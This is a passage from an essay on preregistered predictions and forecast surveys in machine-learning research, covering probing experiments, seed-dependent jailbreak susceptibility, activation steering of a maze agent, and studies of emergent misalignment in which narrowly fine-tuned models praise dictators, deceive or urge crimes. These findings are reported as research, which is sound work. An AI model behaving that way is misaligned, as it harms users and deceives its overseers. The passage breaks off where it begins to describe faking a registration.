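The condition for falsifying the boundary theory was not met, although both of the theory's predictions failed. Meeting it would have required the two rules with the least support to survive and the two with the most support to be lost. A theory could pass that test and still be useless for locating the boundary. The results still fit the qualitative account that more support helps a rule last and that reversing the support eliminates it. The data do not yet show how much support is enough.

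### Does a model keep only what it needs?

In 2026 another researcher tested a broader adaptive explanation on small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. Earlier work had shown that a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello tracks the positions of the pieces. The researcher proposed that a network represents a feature of its world if it needs that feature to predict the next token, and leaves it out otherwise.

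The researcher checked for features with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a feature from the network's internal numbers. A probe can get some information even from an untrained network, so the researcher subtracted its score on an untrained network from its score on the trained one. A difference above +0.10 would count as finding the feature. The researcher put this threshold and the predictions in a public repository before training the models the predictions were about.

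In the first test, a network with 2 million parameters learned to continue paths through 100,000 small mazes. The theory implied that the network would not represent the starting cell, because the next step depends only on the current cell and the goal. A probe for the starting cell scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.152 before rounding. The prediction failed, though it would have passed with a threshold of 0.20.

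The researcher responded by weakening the theory. Transformers use a mechanism called *attention* to copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and it might carry a token's information forward whether or not the network needs it. The researcher called this "carry-through" and predicted that features located at a particular place in the input would persist, while useless features that the network has to calculate would still be absent.

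The next test used records of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. The size category of the first request in a session sits at a fixed place in the input, so carry-through implied that the network would represent it. The number of large responses so far has to be counted along the way, and the researcher thought it doesn't help predict the next token, so the prediction was that the network would not represent it. The difference was +0.168 for the first feature, as predicted, and +0.291 for the second, against the prediction. Longer sessions tend to contain more large responses, so the probe might have been detecting only how far along the session was. An analysis added later controlled for this, and the difference was still +0.220.

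| Feature | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of a maze | At most +0.10 | +0.152 | Failed |
| Size of the first server request | At least +0.10 | +0.168 | Passed |
| Running count of large responses | At most +0.10 | +0.291, or +0.220 after the correction | Failed |

The researcher then gave up the claim that usefulness decides what a network represents, and kept only carry-through, as a claim about the architecture. This may be a fair revision or a way of rescuing the theory. The researcher credits carry-through with two successes out of two, but invented it to explain the maze result, so only the server records were a test of it. The researcher gives it roughly a 40 per cent chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it.

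On both registered tasks, mazes and server records, the researcher checked that the networks predicted new sequences about as well as familiar ones, but not that the steps they chose were valid. Comparing trained with untrained networks guards against some errors, but it would have been better to also require valid steps before analyzing the networks. Even so, the presence of the starting cell in the network looks like a by-product of how the network is built, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. The researcher had publicly predicted that it wouldn't be there.

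### One name for each thing

Young children tend to assume that each object has only one name, which psychologists call *mutual exclusivity*. If a child sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears the word "dax", the child will usually take it to mean the unfamiliar object. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models learn the same assumption from speech addressed to children.

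The test compares two prompts. One is "there is a cup and a book. this is a", and the other inserts "that is a cup" before the last sentence. A model with mutual exclusivity should treat "cup" as already assigned and give it a lower probability in the second prompt. In a pilot with a single model, naming the cup had instead made "cup" more likely. Cacioli then registered four hypotheses on the Open Science Framework and trained 45 new models, with five seeds for each combination of three sizes (from 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters) and three training lengths.

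As Cacioli had predicted in the registration, the repetition effect appeared in all nine combinations, in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. Models also sometimes seemed to match an invented word to a new object, and Cacioli predicted that they would do so at least as often when the prompt mentioned no familiar object to rule out. This held in all nine combinations too, so the apparent matching was probably due to similarities between the invented words. A third hypothesis was that, in all nine combinations, the repetition effect would grow with every repetition in more than half the cases. This held in eight combinations, but in the ninth, which had the largest models and the longest training, the effect grew with every repetition in 12 of 25 cases. Cacioli reported the hypothesis as only partly confirmed.

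The fourth hypothesis, that no combination would show mutual exclusivity, follows from the first, so it is not counted separately. The pilot had also shown the likely direction of the first two results. The new runs could still have shown that the pilot model was unusual or that larger models behave differently. Their results make both much less likely for models of this size.

The registered tests provide less support for Cacioli's explanation, which attributes the effect to the way parents talk. When a parent uses one of the nouns in the test, there is on average a 36 per cent chance that it will come up again within three sentences, so a model lowers its loss by expecting repetition. If this is right, the effect might be stronger for nouns that parents repeat more. An unregistered check found no such relationship (a correlation of −0.15), though with only nine nouns it could easily have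 missed one. Cacioli suggests that repetition explains the direction of the effect and that other factors explain its size. That may be true, but the registered tests did not vary the amount of repetition in the text. Training models on text with fewer repetitions would test the explanation directly.

### Predicting when an ability appears

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a model would acquire an ability in each training run. The ability depends on an *induction head*, a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Induction heads rely on a simpler *previous-token head*, which keeps track of the token just before the current one, so Howe used the appearance of the previous-token head as an early sign that the ability would emerge.

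The main experiment trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings and different seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order of the alarms matched the order in which the ability appeared almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.977), whereas a forecast based only on the settings would have been the same for every run. Howe had registered a comparison with the training loss that scored only this ordering, and the loss had the same correlation. But the alarms gave a typical warning of 975 steps, while the loss gave only 50, by which time the ability was already appearing. Howe reported the registered comparison as a failure and argued that future tests should also score the length of the warning.

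Before testing new models, Howe fixed a rule that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule was right for all ten runs of a wider network and for nine of ten runs on a new language. But halving the learning rate, or the number of examples per step, more than doubled the delay. Under a replacement rule, the ability appears at roughly 1.19 times the step of the alarm. This was right for all five new runs, but the tested range was about four times as wide. For an alarm at step 5,000, it runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, compared with the original 300 steps.

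Howe predicted that a previous-token head would form even in a language without repeated passages, where an induction head is useless, but it did not. Howe then proposed an adaptive explanation, that in this simple language keeping track of the previous token lowers the loss only when passages repeat. To test this, Howe designed a language in which the previous token was useful for another reason, and registered the prediction that the head would form there even in models that could not develop the full ability. It formed in all ten. Two earlier designs for this language had failed, one because no model could learn it, so the result is not quite a success at the first attempt, but it supports the explanation much better than the original failure did.

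### How much depends on the seed

The seed changed only the timing in Howe's models, but it can change which traits a model ends up with. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. They used 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, which had pretrained three models with different seeds on each of 25 bodies of text. They trained two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 models, using the same examples in a different order, for 150 in all. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts worked on which models.

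| What two models share | Average correlation between the prompts that work on them |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, in separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues predicted that changing the text would matter at least as much as changing the pretraining run, but changing the run mattered much more. Using a separate run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the text lowered it by only another 0.032. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one most effective on one model was also the most effective on a second model in 67 per cent of cases when both came from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent when they came from separate runs on the same text.

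Repeating the seed did not solve the problem. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. The correlation among the resulting families of models was 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the figure for a shared run. Graphics processors can add numbers in slightly different orders, and small rounding differences may build up over a long run. Recording the seed in a plan therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can recreate the model.

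About half of the variation between models in the overall jailbreak success rate came from the pretraining text, about a third from the pretraining run, and the rest from the order of the safety examples. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining texts using one model trained on each, the order was the reverse of that given by the six-model averages in 23.4 per cent of cases. For texts whose averages differed by at least 2 percentage points, the figure was 14.8 per cent.

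The reason is that a single model's rate typically lies 3.44 points from the long-run average for its text, while the averages for the 25 texts differ from one another by about as much. Using n separately pretrained models reduces the error to

3.44/√n

which is 1.99 points for three models. Getting it down to 1 point would take 12. The 23.4 per cent may be too low as a measure of real mistakes, because the six-model averages include the models being checked and have an error of about 1.8 points themselves.

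Chang and colleagues registered this question before collecting the data, but predicted only that the share of misleading comparisons would not be negligible. They gave no number, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure. The estimate is still useful because they had decided in advance what to measure, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

Another of their predictions passed because of a flaw in the registered plan. They looked at pairs of jailbreak templates whose success rates differed by 2 to 5 points, and predicted that the order would reverse between models from separate pretraining runs at least twice as often as between models that shared a run. It reversed 3.1 times as often. They then noticed that they had sorted the pairs by an average that included both of the models being compared, which inflates the number of reversals. When they sorted by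 one model's results alone, the ratio fell to 1.5, below the predicted 2. They published both figures.

The program that judged the answers also overestimated the average success rate of the jailbreaks, putting it at 53 per cent. A check by hand lowered this to about 28 per cent. In a sample of 1,200 answers labelled by people, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more, though the difference was somewhat smaller than with the program's labels.

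The same variation between pretraining runs can undermine adaptive explanations of a single model, which attribute its behavior to what training rewarded. A laboratory might say its chat model gives in to users who claim to be doctors because the safety examples rewarded deference to experts, even though a second pretraining run with the same examples would have produced a model that resists those users and gives in to users who claim to be novelists.

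### Small models and missing studies

All of these training experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones. Li and Sreedhar trained all their models in about 36 hours on a single graphics processor. By comparison, Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

An effect seen in small models may also disappear in larger ones. Li and Sreedhar tested their pronoun rule on saved checkpoints of Pythia, a set of public models trained by other researchers. They correctly predicted that smaller models would lose more of the rule. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, lost the most, and the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. Their explanation might still hold for rarer rules in larger models, but nobody has tried the edits there.

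Researchers can register predictions about larger models if they don't have to train them. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, measured how Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, represent 171 emotions. Hollowell's registered prediction was that a single main dimension would account for more of the differences between emotions in larger models. The share instead fell from 31.6 per cent in the smallest base model to 26.7 per cent in the largest. The study tested a prediction about size, but Google had already trained the models, and the smaller two learned partly from a larger model's outputs while the largest did not. The result is therefore weak evidence about what any particular part of the training produced.

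The biggest gap is that registered predictions appear to be rare for the traits that worry AI safety researchers most, namely the motives a model will acquire and whether it will behave badly after a certain kind of training. The experiments above deal with pronouns, mazes, repeated words and jailbreaks. None of the training experiments used reinforcement learning, the stage at which explanations based on rewarded motives are most common, and Chang and colleagues deliberately stopped before it.

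*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a fine-tuning study of agents that give definite answers to unanswerable questions, comes fairly close to preregistration. It set its main measure of truthfulness before fine-tuning any model, and planned a comparison with answerable questions because a model that declined everything would otherwise seem to do well. It also lists two wrong predictions: that training on preferences would make the answers worse, and that removing a related group of training examples would reduce what carried over to that subject. These commitments were in the project's own notes, not a public registry, and the study concerns a habit of answering more than a motive.

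*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representations, and found that closer prompts drew worse behaviour after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Researchers can calculate the distances before fine-tuning, so the effect is a good candidate for a registered prediction. But they can also try several distance measures after seeing the behaviour, so the correlation alone does not amount to a prediction.

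*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If so, a researcher who expects the effect and one who doubts it could each choose a reasonable set of examples that produces the result they predicted. A registered study would have to specify the examples before fine-tuning and use several sets to show that the result didn't depend on the formatting.

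## What do forecasts collected before release show?

Most of the registered predictions in the previous section came from the researchers who ran the experiments. In a forecast survey, other people answer similar questions, so readers can check any later claim that everybody knew the answer. If the forecasters say which theory they are relying on, readers can also see which theory led people to expect which result.

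### Designing and scoring a survey

It is better for survey organisers to draw up a list of forecasters that includes supporters of rival theories, invite everyone on it, and report how many replied. If they instead post the questions in public and count whoever replies, most answers will probably come from people who already follow the work. Forecasters need roughly as much detail about the experiment as a registration would contain, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that they misunderstood the question. They should also disclose anything they have heard about the results.

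Organisers should ask for probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that flattery will increase by at least 15 points, because written comments are hard to check. Someone who expects "a bit more flattery" can claim success after almost any result.

Forecasters can infer a result from the question they are asked. If the question is whether a model will praise dictators, they may guess that one did, because researchers rarely ask this unless they have seen it happen. Organisers can hide the real result among *decoys*, which are plausible outcomes that did not occur. If they collect the forecasts before running the experiment, the questions can't reveal the result because the organisers don't know it yet.

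A common way to score a probability is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose three people forecast whether the approval-trained models in the invented registration will flatter at least 15 percentage points more often than the comparison models.

| Forecast | Score if they do | Score if they don't |
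|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Confident forecasters do very well or very badly, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent. The score also rewards honesty. If the event would happen in a fraction q of repeated experiments, a forecaster who says p will score on average

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters who believe that the chance is q can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. The second term stays the same however much they know. If 70 per cent of seeds would produce the event, even someone who knew this would average 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, not much better than 0.25. The score on a single question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

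### A questionnaire about a mouse and some cheese

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, asked readers of an online forum in early 2023 to forecast what his team would report about a small neural network. Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through mazes. The mouse started at the bottom left and earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so during training, heading for the cheese also meant heading for the top right. Turner asked what the mouse would do when the cheese was somewhere else.

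His team favoured *shard theory*, which holds that training gives a network several goals, or shards, each of which has more influence in situations like those where it was rewarded. A more traditional view is that the network plans towards a single goal. The team had just finished the first phase of its experiments, during which members wrote down their own predictions. Turner promised to publish the results even if they were unimpressive or did not confirm his hunches. He also asked readers not to infer from the questionnaire that the methods had worked, since researchers are less likely to share null results.

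Some questions called for a description of the mouse's behaviour in the reader's own words, but most called for probabilities, often at several thresholds. One question was whether the team could change the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes as it runs) so that the mouse got the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent less often, without making the mouse much worse at reaching the top right. For another, readers had to divide 100 per cent between a single goal, several goals that depended on the situation, and something weirder. Four readers gave the single goal 0.5, 10, 10 and 80 per cent. Because these forecasts were recorded in advance, the reader who gave 80 per cent would find it hard to claim later to have expected several goals.

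The team published its main findings on 11 March 2023. It had compared the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of choosing the path to the cheese at a fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, a drop of 96 per cent, and the mouse headed for the top right more often. The forecast question was about how often the mouse reached the cheese, which is slightly different, but if we treat the two measures as equivalent, the edit passed the 90 per cent threshold and missed the 99 per cent one. Three readers had answered this question, and the most doubtful of them scored worst on the 90 per cent threshold and best on the 99 per cent one. The readers gave probabilities of 70, 66 and 50 per cent for the first threshold, which score 0.09, 0.12 and 0.25, and 55, 60 and 25 per cent for the second,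 which score 0.30, 0.36 and 0.06.

The team found that raising a single activation could often draw the mouse to a chosen spot. The questionnaire had asked readers how likely it was that the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places in at least 75 per cent of random mazes. For edits to at most 0.01 per cent of activations, readers gave probabilities from 1 to 40 per cent. Nobody can score these forecasts, because the team did not count how many mazes the edit worked in. It worked best towards the top right and did not work at all in one of three randomly generated mazes that the team displayed.

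One reader also answered the questions in an appendix about which distances would affect the mouse's choice at a fork, after controlling for the other distances. Peli, who did the team's statistics, later analysed more than 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top right, and some of the reader's answers can be scored against the results.

| Distance expected to make the mouse likelier to take the cheese when it is shorter | Reader's forecast | Later finding | Brier score |
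|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right, in a straight line | 90% | Strong evidence for it | 0.01 |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | 73% | Strong evidence for it | 0.07 |
| Cheese to top right, in steps | 92% | Not supported | 0.85 |
| Fork to top right, in a straight line | 35% | Not supported | 0.12 |
| Fork to cheese, in a straight line | 70% | Weak evidence for it | 0.09 or 0.49 |

The average for the first four is 0.26. The average for all five is 0.23 if we count the weak evidence in the last row as a success, and 0.31 if we count it as a failure. Someone who always answers 50 per cent would score 0.25, so this reader did better than that only if the last row counts as a success.

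The theories' predictions also differ most clearly in the last row. If an agent merely prefers to get its reward sooner, the number of steps to the cheese should affect its behavior, but straight-line distance should have no additional effect. The team expected an additional effect because of shard theory, and Turner had proposed testing for it before the project began. The first report presented the effect as one of its main results. But when Peli checked 10,000 new runs, the statistical model was no less accurate without straight-line distance. Turner came to think the effect should not have been a headline result.

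Two questions depended on the team's later judgement. They asked for the probability that "we will conclude that" the network contained at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the top right, and that retraining was a more promising way to change the mouse's behaviour than editing. One reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of a number, and another asked what the phrase meant. Those who answered the question about sub-policies gave probabilities of 60 to 85 per cent. The team later decided that the network had more than two goals, because the mouse sometimes settled well short of the top right. That may be correct, but the team also favoured the theory that implied it, so the readers were partly forecasting the team's opinion. The team could have avoided this by naming a measurement in advance or by asking someone outside the project to judge.

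The respondents were volunteers, and one of them had already talked to the team about its results. Another reader criticized the method because people who learn only that a prediction was wrong can explain the error away and keep whichever assumption they prefer. That reader suggested writing down what to expect if an assumption is true and if it is false, which would have tied the answers more closely to shard theory and its rivals.

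### The survey on emergent misalignment

Some researchers have surveyed experts about a much more alarming result, emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original 2025 finding. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared.

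According to their announcement of the paper, the researchers gave experts a long list of possible results before publishing and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with plausible alternatives, and the experts rated the real ones as highly surprising. With these alternatives in the list, respondents couldn't simply pick out the strangest item and claim to have foreseen it. But the experts rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their answers can't be given a Brier score, and readers can't tell whether they would have given a real result a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance.

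The survey is good evidence against the claim that everyone knew the result in advance. One of the discoverers writes in *finding emergent misalignment* that they could easily have missed the effect. The experiment was a low priority, and OpenAI's automatic check on fine-tuning data nearly got in the way. A stricter check might have forced the researchers to use fewer examples, and with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000 the effect is very weak.

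The size of the effect that the experts failed to foresee is less clear. The best-known figure, a 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. On a preregistered set of 48 questions, the rate was 6 per cent. In an online discussion of the follow-up work, a critic objected that nobody had explained how the researchers chose the eight. The critic added that the more exact rate on the 48 questions, 5.7 per cent, was barely above the 5.2 per cent for a comparison model trained to comply with harmful requests. If the researchers picked questions on which the model had already misbehaved, that would inflate the rate, but it could not create misbehaviour in a model that never misbehaves. The eight questions therefore still show that the model had changed, though the 48 give a better idea of how often the change would matter.

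The choice of test questions also affects how a forecast scores. Someone who gave a 30 per cent chance of a misalignment rate above 10 per cent would score 0.49 on the eight questions and 0.09 on the 48. A survey that asks for forecasts about a trait therefore needs to specify the test as precisely as a preregistration does.

### What the replications found

Later researchers found widely varying rates of misaligned answers. In 2025, one group tried to produce the effect more clearly. A 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. The standard chat version of the same model did not become misaligned at all. When the group instead fine-tuned chat models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, the models gave misaligned answers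 18 to 39 per cent of the time.

The critic replied that this made the training much more like the test, since both now consisted of advice in plain English. Members of the group answered that a model which had learned to recommend the wrong vitamin had still generalised a long way when it advised a user to murder her husband. They disagreed about what counts as "broad" generalisation, which forecasters would also need to know.

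Rates of around 5 per cent are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Position* (2026) used the eight selected questions to test models fine-tuned on harmless statements of aesthetic and scatological preferences. These models gave misaligned answers about as often as models trained on insecure code had in other researchers' tests. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on both versions of the code, and the version for a security course produced at least as much misalignment as the plain one.

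| Model and fine-tuning data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 8 selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 48 preregistered | 6% |
| 32-billion-parameter programming model, insecure code | 8 selected | 6% |
| 32-billion-parameter chat model, bad advice | 8 selected | 18–39% |
| Nadaf's model, insecure code | 8 selected | 1.8–5.2% |
| Nadaf's model, the same code as course material | 8 selected | 4.5–8.0% |
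| *Position*, aesthetic preferences | 8 selected | 5.9% |
| *Position*, scatological preferences | 8 selected | 4.5% |

The groups used different models and graders, so only rows from the same group can be compared closely.

The largest replication among these studies, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. The biggest increase on its six tests was in deception, at 23 percentage points, and its own alignment test showed an increase of 13 points. It then fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, and only two, both very large, showed a significant effect with both random seeds. By contrast, Evans, one of the original researchers, reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that among OpenAI's models the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in those trained to reason at length before they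 answer. The effect seems to be real in some large models but unreliable in most smaller ones.

Some of the measured misalignment may instead be irrelevant rambling or a lack of knowledge. A student project, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on several ordinary data sets and tested it on the 48 preregistered questions. The usual grader found some misalignment, but many of the answers it flagged had these simpler causes. A model trained on fiction answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and a model trained on customer support lacked the knowledge of electricity needed to warn a user away from a socket. When the students told the grader to ignore cases like these, the misalignment rates fell. One of the original researchers replied that such errors matter more for comparing the effect's strength in different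 models than for deciding whether it exists.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes replacing the single rate with separate measures of eight behaviours, because two models with similar overall rates can behave badly in different ways. A survey could also ask about each behaviour separately. For example, the experts might have expected more deception but still have been astonished by the praise of dictators.

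Researchers have since begun to build tools that forecast emergent misalignment. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) instructs a language model to judge a fine-tuning dataset by features that earlier research had linked to the effect, such as whether the examples teach the assistant a coherent bad character. Successful forecasts of this kind would show that the field has learned from the discovery, but not that anyone could have foreseen it in 2024, because the instructions contain later findings.

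### How well can people and models predict experiments?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected forecasts for a trial it published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24 per cent of their time. Economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning researchers 38 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with the tools, yet afterwards the programmers believed they had saved 20 per cent. METR reported a follow-up with newer tools in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR also warned that some programmers had held back tasks they did not want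 to do without AI. The newer tools may well save time, but this doesn't make the original forecasts right, because they were about the tools of early 2025.

Experts may be poor at predicting research results in general. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in language technology and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority was right about 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, which is about the same as chance. Taking only the best forecaster on each topic raised this to 60 per cent, but Wen and colleagues chose those forecasters by their scores on the same pairs.

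They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. The model judged 29 of the 45 pairs correctly (64.4 per cent), and about 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585. It beat the experts by only seven pairs, and a coin-tosser's score on 45 pairs typically varies by about 7 percentage points. The 45 pairs were also chosen to be hard, so the experts might have done better on the full set.

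Without fine-tuning, leading models of the time did no better than chance, although the scoring may have slightly understated their accuracy. Wen and colleagues showed each model every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and marked it wrong if it changed its answer. Random guessing would score only 25% under this rule.

Newer models do better, at least on small problems. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose 288 changes to working programs for tasks such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Half of the changes had to be meant to improve the program's score and half to make it worse. Even the intended effect of a change was an unreliable forecast of its actual effect. Changes meant to improve the score did so 52 per cent of the time for Kimi K3, 62 per cent for GPT-6 Astra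 and 88 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

Five models then predicted the new score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69 per cent of the time but accounted for only 13 per cent of the variation. All five underestimated large changes, and even Opus 5.5 typically did so by about 40 per cent. In one case, GPT-6 Astra tried to make the dog-breed program worse by proposing a stronger penalty on large parameter values. Opus 5.5 also expected the change to do harm, but it greatly improved the program.

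Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they don't know how much of the remaining error was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to find out in *TasteVal*. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that people and AI systems had proposed while working on four research tasks. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next in the same series, and capped the result at 2. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608.

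They then repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. The results varied enough that even a forecaster who knew the true average for every experiment would have an error of about 0.211. This error corresponds to the q(1 − q) term in the Brier score. The best models had closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. They may be nearer the limit than that suggests, because 0.211 excludes differences in how a programmer might implement the same instructions. If the trend continues, Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030.

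In one study, a version of Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. Before seeing a result, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping the experiment early. It did somewhat better overall than the ordinary version, though the difference could have been due to chance.

All these studies were about scores and rankings. A model that can predict the effect of a larger penalty on a dog-breed program may not help predict whether a chat model will start to praise dictators. To find out, researchers would have to collect forecasts about many traits, including those that did not appear.

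### Surprise and support

An unexpected result can't refute a theory that nobody used to make a forecast. The experts were surprised by emergent misalignment, so their informal expectations were wrong, or at least incomplete. But their surprise doesn't count against the general idea that training selects whatever it rewards, because nobody had used that idea to give the result a low probability.

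The surprise also doesn't support explanations proposed later. Evans suggests that the fine-tuning gave the model an incentive to behave maliciously when it wrote code, while nothing pushed it to stay well behaved elsewhere. This adaptive explanation may be true, but if the model had kept behaving well in ordinary conversation, someone could have said that training rewarded bad code and gave the model no reason to change anything else.

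Forecasts are most useful where theories disagree. Nadaf compares two explanations of emergent misalignment. The first is *inference*, in which the model treats the bad examples as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then behaves like that author everywhere. The second is *accumulation*, in which the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. The explanations differ on what happens when researchers spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects instead of one. Inference implies more misalignment, because a person who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be bad in general, while accumulation suggests a weaker effect.

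If supporters of the inference account had given an increase an 80 per cent chance, and supporters of the accumulation account had given it 20 per cent, an increase would favour the inference account by four to one. If both groups had given it 80 per cent, an increase would favour neither account. In both cases, it would not matter how surprising other people found the result.

Nadaf found an increase. The strongest form of the inference account implies that the model's internal numbers can move in some direction without affecting the pretraining loss, but in another test Nadaf found no such direction. Both results come from a single 14-billion-parameter model. Supporters of the accumulation account don't have to accept the first result as evidence against it unless they had agreed beforehand that the account implied dilution, and the same applies to supporters of the inference account and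 the second result.

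## How can a reader know that the prediction came first and the plan was kept?

If supporters of the inference and accumulation accounts had published opposing forecasts, readers would still need to know that both sides wrote them before Nadaf's results came out. Readers of any registered prediction don't see the work being done, so they depend on a dated record of the plan and a comparison of that record with the finished paper. Even a reliably dated record can leave out experiments run before it was made.

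### What each kind of record proves

The weakest record is a dated file on the researcher's own computer, because anyone can change a computer's clock. Researchers often add a *hash*, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash. If a reader saw a hash in March and the plan the authors release in June has the same hash, the plan has not changed since March. But the reader must have seen the hash in March, because authors who kept it to themselves could have written the plan and calculated its hash in June, then put a March date on both.

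In each run of the experiment in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026), 32 agents powered by the same small language model discussed a claim about the climate for eight rounds. From tests of single agents, Fukushima predicted that the group could not settle on the wrong answer if each agent read, on average, fewer than about 6.4 of the 31 others. Before running any groups, Fukushima saved the prediction and the rules for judging it in a file, and recorded its time stamp and hash in the project's repository. The paper describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry", and Fukushima planned to make the repository public later. Readers therefore have to rely on Fukushima's own account of the order of events.

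A public repository is better because other people can copy it. Each saved version, or *commit*, has a hash that depends on its contents and on the versions before it. But in Git, the standard system for this, authors can set a commit's date to whatever they like, and they can replace the whole history before anyone has copied it. A reader therefore needs to know when somebody else could first see the commit. The hosting company's records or an archived copy may confirm that date, though few readers will check.

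An outside registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, records the date itself and doesn't let authors edit the text afterwards. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) registered the plan with OSF and also published the commit and hash of the file it came from, so a reader can check that the plan in the repository is the one that OSF dated.

None of these records shows how many other plans the authors made. A hash hides a file's contents until its author releases them, so someone can publish hashes of three files that predict a flattering model, a blunt one and something in between, then reveal only the file that turned out to be right. Private registrations allow the same trick. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical submissions, while OSF makes registrations public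 after an embargo. These rules will catch lazy attempts, but a determined researcher could presumably reword the plans or spread them over several registries.

| Record | What a reader can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dated file or hash that the authors kept | That the file matches the hash | When the authors wrote it |
| Commit in a public repository | The text, and the date if someone else saw it at the time | Private work before the commit |
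| Private registration, released later | The text and the date | Earlier private work, and registrations the authors never released |
| Public registration from the first day | The text and the date | Earlier private work |

### How to register a result you already have

Every row of the table leaves room for earlier private work. When a training run is expensive, secret trial runs are expensive too, but a small model like Li and Sreedhar's takes only half an hour to train. A dishonest researcher working with models of that size could proceed like this:

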